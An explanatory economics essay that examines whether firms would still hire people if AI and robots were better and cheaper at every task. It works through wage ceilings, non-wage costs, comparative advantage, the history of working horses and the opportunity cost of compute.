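# Would firms still hire people if machines were better and cheaper at every task?

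## What the argument says and the economics it uses

For centuries, machines have taken over some kinds of work and people have moved on to others. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a more extreme case, in which machines become both better and cheaper than people at everything. Some people argue that firms would then have no reason to employ anyone. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith describes engineers, founders and investors who are certain that AI will put a lot of people out of work. They expect wages to eventually fall below subsistence and the population to live on welfare paid for by the owners of the AI.

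The idea is two hundred years old. On 30 June 1821 the economist David Ricardo wrote to his colleague J. R. McCulloch, in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, that if machinery could do all the work labour then did, "there would be no demand for labour". He added that only people who could buy or hire a machine would be entitled to consume anything. Ricardo's older arguments had just persuaded McCulloch that machinery never hurts workers, but Ricardo had since changed his mind. His statement about demand for labour leaves out cost. A machine that can do all the work might still cost more than a person, so the modern argument also considers price.

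### The argument in steps

1. Machines can do every task that firms pay people to do, now or in the future.
2. Machines do each of those tasks at lower cost than people, and at equal or better quality.
3. Firms choose the cheapest way to produce.
4. So firms hire nobody.

*Uniform dominance*, the combination of steps 1 and 2, means that machines beat people at every task, present and future, on both cost and quality. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is nearly the same idea. But the survey told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a juror, while uniform dominance includes those aspects.

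Step 3 is ordinary economics, somewhat idealized. The post *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes firms as "rational cost-minimizers" that use whatever inputs give the most output per dollar, unless policy stops them. The writer concedes that many roles in real organizations survive because of friction and social connections, but expects the friction to erode.

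The trouble starts at step 4, because "firms hire nobody" has at least three meanings:

- Firms hire nobody at today's wages.
- Firms hire nobody at a wage people can live on.
- Firms hire nobody at any positive wage.

If firms would hire nobody at today's wages but would hire people at lower ones, everyone might still have a job. If firms would hire nobody even at a *subsistence wage* (the pay needed to buy the necessities of life), people might still find work below that wage, but they would need other income to survive. Employers would have no use for people at all only if they would hire nobody at any positive wage.

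Steps 1 to 3 show only that firms wouldn't hire people at today's wages. An example from the blog Slate Star Codex, which presents it as the case for mass unemployment, illustrates this. In the example, a perfect android does everything people do, only better, and costs $10 to buy and $1 an hour to run. Every business owner would buy androids, and no one could find work paying more than $1 an hour. But someone who could match the android's output and was willing to work for 90 cents an hour could still find work.

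The android therefore sets a *wage ceiling*, the most a firm would pay a person before a machine becomes the cheaper choice. If the android does twice as much work in an hour as a person, the ceiling is 50 cents, and if it does ten times as much, the ceiling is 10 cents. On these terms, the ceiling never reaches zero, however good the android is.

The argument needs another premise to get from a low wage ceiling to no hiring at all. That premise could concern *non-wage cost*, which is what a firm spends on employing a person beyond pay: supervision, workspace, insurance, errors and delay. If that comes to $1.20 an hour and an equally productive android costs $1, the firm loses money on the person even at a wage of zero. The premise could instead concern the *reservation wage*, the lowest pay at which a person will take a job. If the ceiling is 50 cents and the reservation wage is $5, nobody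 works, even though firms would hire people at 50 cents. Neither quantity appears in the four steps.

A defender could answer that step 2 means cheaper at any wage, however low. The strongest conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already contains it. The economist Brian Albrecht makes a similar complaint in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). Albrecht writes that if AI is a perfect substitute for human labor (a unit-for-unit replacement in every use), any cost advantage leads to 100% AI, and that no essay is needed to prove it. The difficult question is whether AI is a perfect substitute. Even if it is, the result lasts only as long as the cost advantage does, which again depends on wages.

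### Full automation, at today's prices

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) defines *full automation* as a state in which AI and robotics can produce everything people like to consume without human help, and can produce any unit of output using inputs, such as electricity, that "currently cost less than what humans currently earn" for the labor in that unit.

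The definition uses the word "currently" twice, and both uses matter. Suppose a person cleans an office in an hour for $20, and a robot cleans it with $2 worth of electricity. That meets the definition. But once robots are widespread, they can also use the same amount of electricity to draft a contract or set a broken bone, so many more buyers would want it. If they bid its price up to $25, the cleaner is cheaper at $20, even though the robot is no less efficient. Power companies would also build more plants, so the price might never get near $25. We can't tell from the definition which would happen, because it compares the price of electricity and the wage from before robots became widespread.

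Trammell applies this to the common question of why anyone would hire a person at a decent wage when a robot can do the same work for the cost of a kilowatt-hour. People who ask this assume that electricity would keep the price it had before it could power such robots. In the simplest version of that world, a kilowatt-hour can make many valuable things, so power plant owners can sell it for a high price. Trammell concludes that theory alone can't settle whether wages would rise or fall.

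### Absolute and comparative advantage

*Absolute advantage* means being able to produce more of something than another producer with the same amount of input. Uniform dominance is a claim of absolute advantage with price added. Economists have a standard argument, which they trace to Ricardo, that absolute advantage is the wrong basis for deciding who does what.

The economist Josh Hendrickson explains it in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) with an example of two people who grow carrots and bananas. The first two columns of figures show how much of each crop each person can grow by spending all their time on it.

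| Grower | Carrots | Bananas | Carrots given up per banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Adam | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Adam, with new technology | 80 | 20 | 4 |

At first Betty is better at both crops. The last column shows *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative a producer gives up. Betty gives up 2 carrots to grow a banana and Adam gives up 4, so Betty has the *comparative advantage* in bananas because her opportunity cost is lower. Adam has it in carrots, even though he is worse at growing them. Then a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive at everything. He now has the absolute advantage in both crops, but he still gives up 4 carrots to grow a banana, so Betty should still grow bananas.

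Moving Betty entirely to bananas increases the total harvest, even though she is far worse than Adam at growing both crops. Suppose that after Adam's improvement both of them split their time evenly between the crops. Together they grow 45 carrots and 12.5 bananas. If Betty grows only bananas, she produces 5, so Adam needs to grow only 7.5 to keep the banana total the same. He can spend the time saved on carrots, which raises the carrot total by 5, to 50.

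Smith gives an office version of the argument, borrowed from Greg Mankiw's textbook, and Mankiw got it from Paul Samuelson. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one. If an hour of deal-making brings in $1,000, an hour spent typing letters costs the venture capitalist $1,000 in lost income, so it is much cheaper to pay a secretary $60 to type the same letters in two hours.

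Both stories reveal little about pay. Betty's labor is useful to Adam, but the table doesn't show that her share of the harvest would be enough to feed her. Both stories also depend on the better producer having limited time.

### What sets pay

*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose a bakery with three bakers makes 300 loaves a day, and a fourth baker raises that to 360. The fourth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. If a loaf is worth $2 after ingredients, the bakery gains by hiring at any wage below $120 a day, and competition between bakeries pushes pay toward $120. Trammell assumes that wages equal marginal product. He adds that some market power among employers or workers would change nothing important as long as pay stays within some fraction or multiple of marginal product.

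Now let a machine do the fourth baker's work for $30 a day. Bakeries keep adding machines until an extra 60 loaves is worth only about $30, because bread gets cheaper and kitchens get crowded. By then the baker's marginal product is worth about $30 too. This is the wage ceiling again, reached from the other side. (It is a result about one trade. Trammell warns against assuming that it carries over to an economy in which every trade expands at once.)

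The *labor share* is the fraction of total income that goes to wages. In an economy with an income of 100 and wages of 60, it is 60%. A collapse in the labor share need not mean a collapse in pay, though people often treat the two as the same. If machines raise total income to 1,000 and the labor share drops to 10%, wages rise to 100, but if the share drops to 3%, wages fall to 30. Trammell says that in almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly shrink the labor share. Which effect is larger depends on the model.

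### Tasks and the hiring rule

Economists who study automation mostly use the *task model*, which divides production into tasks and allocates each one to people or machines. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a review of the approach, uses the smartphone as an example. Making one involves designing it, producing the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, tracking inventory, running the back office, and marketing and delivering the finished phone. Craft workers, low-skill workers, robots or a mixture of them could do the assembly. The model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within any single task, but they are imperfect substitutes across the whole economy because each specializes in the tasks where it has a comparative advantage.

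The review dates the idea to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that shift production from labor to capital. It also distinguishes two often-confused kinds of change: tools such as a better drill, which make a worker more productive at a task, and automation, which moves the task from the worker to a machine. In this model, automation always lowers the labor share and can lower the real wages of the workers it displaces.

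Hendrickson reduces the assignment of tasks to a single line. Let *w* be the wage and *c* the price of a unit of *compute*, the computing capacity that AI systems use up when they work. Let *L(j)* be what a person produces at task *j* per unit of labor, and *A(j)* what AI produces per unit of compute. A person does task *j* when

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*

Each side is the cost of getting one unit of the task done. Take a clerk who earns $20 an hour and processes 10 insurance claims in that time, so that a claim costs $2. If compute costs $1 a unit and AI processes 5 claims with it, a claim costs 20 cents and the AI gets the work. Multiplying both sides by *L(j)* turns the rule into a wage ceiling:

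*w < c × L(j) / A(j)*

The ceiling for claims is $2 an hour. Suppose the clerk can also make 6 phone calls an hour, and AI makes 2 with a unit of compute. The ceiling for calls is then $3. If the clerk's wage is $20 an hour, the machine is cheaper for both tasks, which is uniform dominance at today's prices. If the wage is $2.50, the firm uses the machine for claims and the clerk for calls, even though neither's abilities have changed. The clerk is worth hiring at any wage below the highest ceiling among the tasks on offer. The rule takes *w* and *c* as given, but Hendrickson also claims that both would move in the worker's favor.

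In some models, low wages protect some human work from automation. Daron Acemoglu and Jonas Loebbing (2026) find that machines can take over moderately complex tasks while people keep the simplest ones. This happens when low-skill wages are low and machines are expensive to use in simple tasks. Minimum wages make it less likely.

The same logic gives an exact condition for when firms would employ no people. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, models a single type of worker and assumes *constant returns*, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. In the model, firms employ no people if people's productivity relative to a machine, at the task where it is highest, is no higher than their reservation wage (the lowest wage they would accept) divided by the rental price of a machine. People who are worse than machines at every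 task therefore still have work if they will accept a low enough wage. For example, if machines are twice as productive at everything and rent for $10 an hour, the dividing line is $5, so people have work if they would accept $4 an hour but not if they hold out for $6.

### Where people disagree

The first disputed assumption is that machines are still cheaper after wages and the price of compute have adjusted. Smith and Hendrickson deny this on grounds of comparative advantage. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but the argument requires that something limit the supply of AI without also limiting people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all valuable work and still finds positive wages, tied to the compute that a worker saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) raises a different objection about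 cost, which contradicts step 2 outright. In that paper, firms stop short of automating a whole task because the last gains in accuracy cost more than the labor they replace.

The four steps also treat a job as a list of tasks that a firm can hand to machines one at a time. Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the tasks in most jobs depend on one another, so doing one badly spoils the rest. A job is then a *bundle*, a set of tasks that one worker does because separating them is costly. Bundling matters a great deal while machines are good at most of a job, but it is less clear what it protects if machines are better at every task, including the work of fitting the tasks together.

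The last part of the premise is breadth, the "every" in "every task". Albrecht points out that demand for labor would reach zero only if no dollar anyone spends paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Economic Forces also sets out two sides on whether that could happen. Imas expects richer people to spend more on goods and services that involve a person, while Trammell doubts that this preference would last as AI makes an ever-growing variety of things.

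## The case that firms would stop hiring people

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, gave the argument its best-known comparison, between workers and horses. He wrote in a 1983 newsletter article that when tractors arrived, a farmer couldn't keep his horses on "by feeding them less oats", because the tractor was still the better buy. He expected workers to face the same problem, writing that "you can produce without them", though unlike horses, they can vote. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes the article at length.

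The oats stand for the wage, so the claim is that lower pay wouldn't save the job. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, had already written that in many operations "even dirt-cheap labor" couldn't compete with very powerful or sophisticated machines. He thought a drastic wage cut would stop firms from adopting new machines for a while, but the machines would keep improving and firms would go back to replacing workers. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange, a million long-distance calls had once taken several thousand operators, then several hundred ten years later, and a few dozen by 1979. Calls per operator can keep rising this way until the last operator leaves, so high output per worker doesn't show that a job is safe.

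Recent versions of the argument are about software rather than tractors. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for people in all labor tasks, including any that people invent later. Moving to a new kind of work would therefore no longer protect displaced workers from competition with machines, as it did when they moved from farms to factories and then to offices. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. He doesn't predict that jobs will disappear, because he thinks anyone can find a job if they will accept an arbitrarily low wage, or none.

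Some employers already talk as if the change were close. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff and said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, quote his prediction that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". Dorsey was talking about existing roles at existing salaries, and firms could cut those roles but still find people worth hiring at lower wages. To show that nobody would be worth hiring at any wage, the argument has to rely on non-wage costs, which pay cuts can't remove.

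### The wage ceiling

In Hendrickson's hiring rule, a firm divides the hourly wage *w* and the price of compute *c* by what each buys at task *j*: *L(j)* from a person and *A(j)* from AI. Now add the non-wage cost, *k*, also per hour. An hour of the person's time costs the firm *w + k*, so the firm prefers the person when

*(w + k) / L(j) < c / A(j)*

Rearranging gives the most the firm would pay for that task:

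*w < c × L(j) / A(j) − k*

The term *c × L(j) / A(j)* is the machine's cost of matching one hour of human output. Since the firm can put the person on whichever task makes this highest, the wage ceiling is

*highest value over all tasks of [c × L(j) / A(j)] − k*

(If *k* differs between tasks, the firm subtracts it task by task before looking for the highest value.) Take a firm with three tasks:

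| Task | Machine's cost of matching one human hour | Ceiling if *k* = $0 | Ceiling if *k* = $5 | Ceiling if *k* = $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | $0.50 | $0.50 | below zero | below zero |
| Stocking shelves | $3 | $3 | below zero | below zero |
| Repairing boilers | $12 | $12 | $7 | below zero |

Someone who repairs boilers saves the firm $12 of machine time an hour, so the firm would pay them up to $12 an hour if hiring them had no other cost. With a non-wage cost of $5 an hour, it would pay up to $7. With a non-wage cost of $15, it would not hire them at any positive wage. So Barnett's point that a job is always available at a low enough wage holds only while the non-wage cost, *k*, is below $12.

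A legal minimum wage can end hiring sooner. If *k* is $5 and the minimum is $8, the firm can't offer the $7 that the person is worth to it, so the job disappears even though both sides might have agreed to that wage. A subsidy of a little over $1 an hour would restore the job. If *k* is $15, the subsidy needed to get someone hired at $8 is more than $11 an hour.

Of the tasks a person can do, only the best one affects the ceiling. If the machine's cost of checking invoices drops from 50 cents to 5 cents, the ceiling doesn't move. But if its cost of repairing boilers drops from $12 to $6, the ceiling at a *k* of $5 falls from $7 to $1. A higher price of compute, *c*, raises the ceiling. If *c* doubles, the boiler cost rises from $12 to $24, and the firm would pay up to $9 even at a *k* of $15. Opportunity cost, meaning what else buyers could do with the compute, sets *c*, and the argument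 holds only if *c* stays low.

The formula applies to one more worker, and only if there is another boiler to repair. If few boilers break and thousands of people want to repair them, competition will push pay below $7. The people left without repair work can't stock shelves instead, because at a *k* of $5 that work isn't worth the cost of having them there.

### What goes into the non-wage cost

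In an ordinary office, the non-wage costs of employing someone are much smaller than the salary. They matter more when machines do most of the work and set its pace, partly because the salary is lower and partly because a slow or careless person holds up an expensive operation.

Employing a person can cost a firm more than wages, and delay is the clearest example. In a hypothetical warehouse, machines worth $600 an hour do everything except approve unusual orders, which a person does. If the machines spend one minute of every hour waiting for the person, the delay costs $10 an hour. If the person also makes one more $200 mistake than a machine would in every 40 hours of work, that adds $5 an hour. The person then costs the firm $15 an hour on top of wages, not counting other expenses such as a desk.

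A firm that hired a person would also have to pay for a desk, lighting, heating, toilets and safe walkways, which a building full of machines could mostly do without. Workers who get hurt on the job can sue, and an outsider can trick or bribe anyone who has a password. Someone also has to supervise the worker. Machines make mistakes and have security flaws too, and a fair comparison includes those in the machine's cost, so only the difference counts against the worker.

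Firms might not keep people even to supervise the machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon which finds that, as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. The likely reason is that when the AI is almost never wrong, a firm will struggle to notice if the person overseeing it stops checking its work.

The weak point in this part of the argument is that *k* could fall too. AI that is better than people at everything is also better at supervising them and catching their mistakes, and robots could build their offices cheaply. The ceiling drops below zero only if *k* falls more slowly than the machine's cost at the person's best task. Delay is the hardest part of *k* to reduce, because its cost is the value of whatever is waiting. But a firm can avoid most of that cost by having people work separately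 from the machines, for example by buying finished chairs from a carpenter who works at home. The carpenter's mistakes and slow days then cost the buyer very little. So the conclusion that nobody is worth hiring at any wage is more plausible for employees in a machine-paced process than for people who sell finished work.

### Could a person make output fall?

Some people go further and claim that a person's marginal product would be negative, meaning that the firm would produce less with them than without them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What about the horses* writes that an extra human "will only get in the way", because the number of AIs isn't limited. The commenter argues that, for what it costs to support a person, a firm could run AI systems that do the job much better. That makes the person a bad buy, but it doesn't make their marginal product negative, because the firm could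 still produce more if the person worked for free.

A worker's marginal product can be negative, though. Suppose a machine decides 100 loan applications and gets 98 right. A human reviewer then overrules 5 of the decisions, correcting 1 mistake but reversing 4 good decisions, which leaves only 95 right. If each wrong decision costs the bank $50, the reviewer's changes cost it $150, on top of the reviewer's pay.

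Comparing machines working alone with the same machines working alongside people would show how common this is, but the commenter offers only an assertion. The closest evidence from the history of the horse suggests the opposite. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that 18.6% of American farms in 1940 had both tractors and draft animals, which was about four-fifths of the farms with tractors. Farmers are unlikely to have fed animals that made their tractors less useful. They used tractors for some tasks and teams of horses for others, and the bank could similarly take the reviewer off loan decisions. A person who does harm at one task may still do some good at another, and the formula uses the best task. The argument doesn't need a negative marginal product, since a positive one smaller than *k* has the same effect on hiring.

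### What happened to the horses

For most of the Industrial Revolution, people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the railway between Liverpool and Manchester. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between the two cities, and by 1833 only one did. But horses still carried goods and passengers the last few miles from the stations, and the railways brought so many that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

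The internal combustion engine then began to displace horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reprinted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960. Over roughly the same period, tractors' share of the pulling power on those farms rose from 11% to 97%.

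Tractors replaced horses one task at a time. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that plowing needed so much power that farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for that. Early tractors were good at plowing but too heavy and too low to work among growing crops, so a farmer who bought one could get rid of the extra horses but still needed the rest. Tractors that could cultivate row crops arrived in the mid-1920s, and rubber tires made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. In terms of the formula, farmers kept a horse as long as it was still worth its upkeep for at least one task.

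The LessWrong essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't help horses. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both, but it has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor saves a fifth of a day and can haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer, who will sell it if it costs $1.50 a day to keep. Clark likewise writes that there was always a wage at which all the English horses could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay for their feed".

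Tractors replaced horses even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. In the comments below the essay, its author guesses that the reason was the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's own time, which tractors did nothing to reduce. Figures from Olmstead and Rhode support this. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 1.7 billion hours of work a year, compared with the years around 1920. Of those hours, 760 million, or about 45%, had been spent looking after animals, which was a cost of using horses on top of the price of feed.

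### How far the comparison holds

Economists often reassure workers that automation creates new jobs by lowering prices, which leaves customers with more money to spend on other things. In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong pointed out that someone could have used the same reasoning about horses a century earlier, saying that scarcity would persist and most horses would still have useful tasks to perform. That prediction would have been wrong, so the reasoning isn't enough on its own to show that people will still have jobs.

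Leontief's forecast also did badly. When he repeated his warning in 1982, US unemployment was above 10%. He saw a chronic upward trend, but as Conversable Economist notes, the rate later spent several long periods at 5.5% or lower. This counts against his timing, but it is little evidence of what would happen if machines were better and cheaper at every task, because the computers of the 1980s were nowhere near that point.

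In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes the fullest case that people aren't like horses. He starts with substitution, arguing that engines were about 100 times better than horses at all of their tasks, whereas AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People could then, he says, specialize where they are least far behind. The history doesn't fit this very well, since early tractors were much better than horses at plowing and useless for cultivating, yet they still replaced horses in the end. Uneven advantages also don't guarantee anyone a job under the formula. In the three-task example, the machine's cost varies from 50 cents to $12, and nobody gets hired once *k* is $15.

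Tabarrok's next point is that people, unlike horses, can use technology. A farmer can drive a tractor, which is why farmers still earn a good living even though food has become so cheap. This is a strong reply to Leontief, whose machines needed operators. It is weaker against uniform dominance, under which a machine also drives the tractor better and more cheaply, so a person with a tool has to compete with a machine that has the same tool. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, its author sketches a model of this competition. People stay employed at a living wage if the technology that helps them work improves fast enough relative to full automation. If it improves by 1% or 2% a year while automation improves by more than 10%, human labor eventually becomes obsolete.

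Tabarrok adds that people own the machines and will spend the proceeds, partly on things that people make. Horses never owned anything. They couldn't vote or choose their work either, and their owners decided how many of them to breed. These are large differences, and they matter a great deal for whether people would live well. Leontief used the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family whose wage income had hardly grown in fifty years, and may have fallen, while their standard of living had risen a lot because they owned the machinery. (Most of their neighbors had left farming by then, as Conversable Economist points out.)

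It's less clear that these differences would get people hired. Someone who lives on dividends has less reason to accept $7 an hour than someone with nothing, so owning property can raise the reservation wage and reduce employment. Voters can pass a minimum wage of $8, which would end hiring in the example, or pay for wage subsidies or forbid machines to do certain jobs, which would keep people in work. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and can vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and for policies that would keep family incomes rising. The horse is a fair comparison for what a cost-minimizing firm would do if left alone, but a bad one for what would happen to people afterwards.

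### Who would buy the products?

A common objection is that firms would stop short of firing everyone, because they need customers and nobody could buy anything if nobody earned a wage.

No single firm gains by keeping workers just to preserve their spending. Suppose a carmaker pays someone $50,000 a year and that person spends an average of $2,000 a year on its cars. Firing them saves the carmaker $50,000 a year and loses it $2,000 in sales. The worker's other lost spending would have gone to supermarkets, landlords and other carmakers.

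Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this with identical firms that sell to the same market and each choose how many tasks to automate. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' products, and a worker who loses a job gets back only part of the lost income. The firms share the total revenue equally. With ten firms, a firm that automates a task therefore keeps all of the saving but bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

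In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, automating a task saves a firm $40, but the displaced worker then spends $60 less on the industry's products. The firm loses only $6 of those sales, so it comes out $34 ahead, while the other nine lose $54 between them. If all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves $40 and loses $60 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off than if none had automated. The firms all foresee this but automate anyway, because each one earns more by automating whatever the others do. In the version of the model where every task is equally easy to automate, the firms replace their entire workforce. A monopolist with the same savings and losses would not automate, because it would bear the whole $60 loss.

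An agreement among firms to automate less doesn't help, because each firm still gains by breaking it. A universal basic income doesn't help either, because in the model it gives people money to spend but doesn't change the $40 saving or the $6 loss. The only remedy that fully works is a tax of $54 on each automated task, equal to the harm done to the other firms.

Falling wages bring back something like the wage ceiling. As pay drops toward the cost of the machine, automation saves less, and eventually firms stop automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution" because the people who keep their jobs earn little more than the machines would cost. Their model assumes wages always stay above that cost, so it doesn't cover what would happen if people became cheaper than machines.

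The model is also a poor guide to whether a whole economy would run out of customers, because it covers a single industry and, in the basic version, the owners spend none of their profits there. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the problem disappears if owners spend half of their profits in the industry. With the numbers in my example, they would need to spend one and a half times their profits, which is impossible. The paper describes the single industry as a cautious assumption, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But profits from one industry also pay for purchases in all the others. Firms need customers with an income, which doesn't have to come from wages. Owners can buy houses and data centers, and governments can tax owners and spend the money.

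For evidence, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, because technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They accept that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough for this pattern to show up.

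## The reply from comparative advantage

Noah Smith accepts that machines could become better than people at everything. In a reply first published in Noahpinion in March 2024, he argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs in that world, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. His reason is that AI uses compute every time it runs, and the world will only ever have a finite amount of compute. Compute limits AI the way time limits the venture capitalist who hires a slower typist. Human brains and muscles don't use compute, so when a person does a job, some compute becomes free for something else.

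### The doctor and the engineer

Smith's main example, in Noahpinion, compares a human doctor with an AI one. Suppose one gigaflop of compute (a billion calculations a second, though the unit doesn't matter here) can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value by doing electrical engineering, but the human doctor has nothing nearly as valuable to do instead.

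| Who sees the patient | Value of the AI's work | Value of the person's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | $1,000 | less than $200 | less than $1,200 |
| The person | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The person gets the appointment, despite being a fifth as productive as the AI.

It may seem odd that a clinic would care what its compute could do for an engineering firm. It doesn't have to, because the price of compute already reflects this. If engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 for a gigaflop, the clinic has to pay about as much, and it loses $1,000 on every AI appointment. A clinic that owns its own computers would make more money by renting them out. Hiring the person is profitable at any wage below $200. (The wage ceiling would allow more, since matching the person's hour takes a fifth of a gigaflop, which costs $400. But no clinic would pay $400 for an appointment worth $200.)

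*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a 2026 post that Seyed Hosseini co-wrote, distinguishes this argument from a simpler reason for hiring people. If a robot costs $200 to cook a meal, people will cook because they are cheaper. Smith's case is closer to a robot that costs $1 to run but uses compute that could earn much more elsewhere. People still cook, because nobody will rent out that compute for $1. The reply is therefore meant to apply even when machines are better at every task and cheap to run.

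Some versions of the reply don't fully accept the premise that machines are better at every task. An article that Econlib published in May 2026 gives the example of a radiologist, who can leave chest X-rays to an algorithm that reads them better and spend more time talking to patients and judging whether an abnormality needs treatment. That is a sensible way to divide the work, and the article mentions the opportunity cost of compute. But it also says people are still the more efficient choice for judgment and physical presence, which is much easier to believe if machines aren't yet very good at them.

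### Adding more compute

Many readers told Smith he had underestimated how cheap compute would get. He replied that "no amount of physical abundance" would make comparative advantage irrelevant. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which makes AI's best uses more valuable. In Smith's view, the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else therefore rises without limit.

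In the example, engineering firms do their most valuable projects first, so each extra gigaflop adds less than the one before. As long as the next gigaflop earns more than $1,000 in engineering, none goes to medicine, and the person's appointment is still worth $200. With enough compute, the next gigaflop earns less than $1,000 in engineering, and owners start renting compute to clinics. Each additional AI appointment is then also worth a little less than the one before.

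Suppose there is now so much compute that one more gigaflop is worth $900 in both uses. AI and the person both see patients. An hour of the person's work saves a fifth of a gigaflop, worth $180, so a clinic would pay up to $180 for that hour.

| Value of one more gigaflop | Who sees patients | Most a clinic would pay the person for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | People | $200 |
| $1,200 | People | $200 |
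| $900 | People and AI | $180 |
| $100 | People and AI | $20 |
| $5 | People and AI | $1 |

Smith is right that more compute never makes the person useless. At any price of compute above zero, a fifth of a gigaflop is worth something, so some positive wage would get the person hired if employing them had no other cost. But the most they could earn has fallen from $200 an hour to $1. They could do better in another job only if they were more than a fifth as productive as AI at it. (Cheap compute would make many products cheap too, so $1 might buy more than it does now.)

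The claim that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit is weaker. The cost could rise that way if demand grew much faster than the supply of compute. If people became so rich that every figure in Smith's original example rose tenfold, the human doctor would earn up to $2,000 an hour. Smith imagines a similar society, with an income of $10 million per person, where nobody hesitates to spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

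However, a high price for compute encourages people to build more of it. If anyone can add another gigaflop for $5, its price can't stay at $2,000 for long, however rich the customers are. A rich patient might be willing to pay $2,000 to see a human doctor, but has no reason to if an AI appointment that is five times as good costs $5, unless they specifically want a human. Human workers will stay well paid only if something stops the supply of compute from catching up with demand.

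Econlib accepts that the wage floor drops as compute gets cheaper, but expects physical limits to slow the drop. It cites figures showing that the cost of running an AI system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It estimates that shrinking transistors to the width of a single atom would increase chip density by only another 140 times.

This is weak evidence that compute will stay expensive. The 140 is a ratio of lengths, 48 nanometres to 0.34, and shrinking transistors that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a flat chip. Chips also became far less than 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from other sources, such as more efficient models. The article argues more convincingly that compute won't be free because data centers will always need land, equipment and electricity.

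### How prices adjust

Hendrickson assumes that AI keeps getting more productive at every task. If wages and the price of compute never changed, AI would eventually be cheaper than people for every task. But as AI improves, firms want more compute and less labor, so wages fall relative to the price of compute. Hendrickson argues that this continues until people are cheaper than AI for at least one task.

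He makes the same point with a third grower, Chris, who joins Adam and Betty when carrots and bananas are still the only crops. Chris doesn't have the lowest opportunity cost for either one, but he can find work because wages adjust.

The clerk from the earlier example shows what this involves. For phone calls, the clerk is cheaper than AI at any hourly wage below three times the price of a unit of compute. If AI becomes ten times as productive, the wage has to be less than 0.3 times that price. There are two very different ways to get there from a compute price of $1:

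- The price of compute stays at $1, and the clerk has to work for less than 30 cents an hour.
- The price of compute rises to $10, and the clerk can still earn almost $3 an hour, the same as before.

The hiring rule holds in both cases. Which one happens depends on how much people want the extra calls and how easily companies can build more computers. If calls keep their value, a unit of compute that makes ten times as many is worth ten times as much. If people have little use for more calls, or for anything else compute can do, the price of compute barely moves and nearly all of the adjustment comes from a cut in the clerk's pay.

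Hendrickson also answers the objection that AI is software, so a firm could start a new copy for every task. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but each copy needs compute to run, so more copies raise demand for compute and push up its price relative to wages. This is a good answer while the supply of compute is roughly fixed, but it is less convincing over the years it takes to build new data centers, because higher prices also lead companies to supply more compute.

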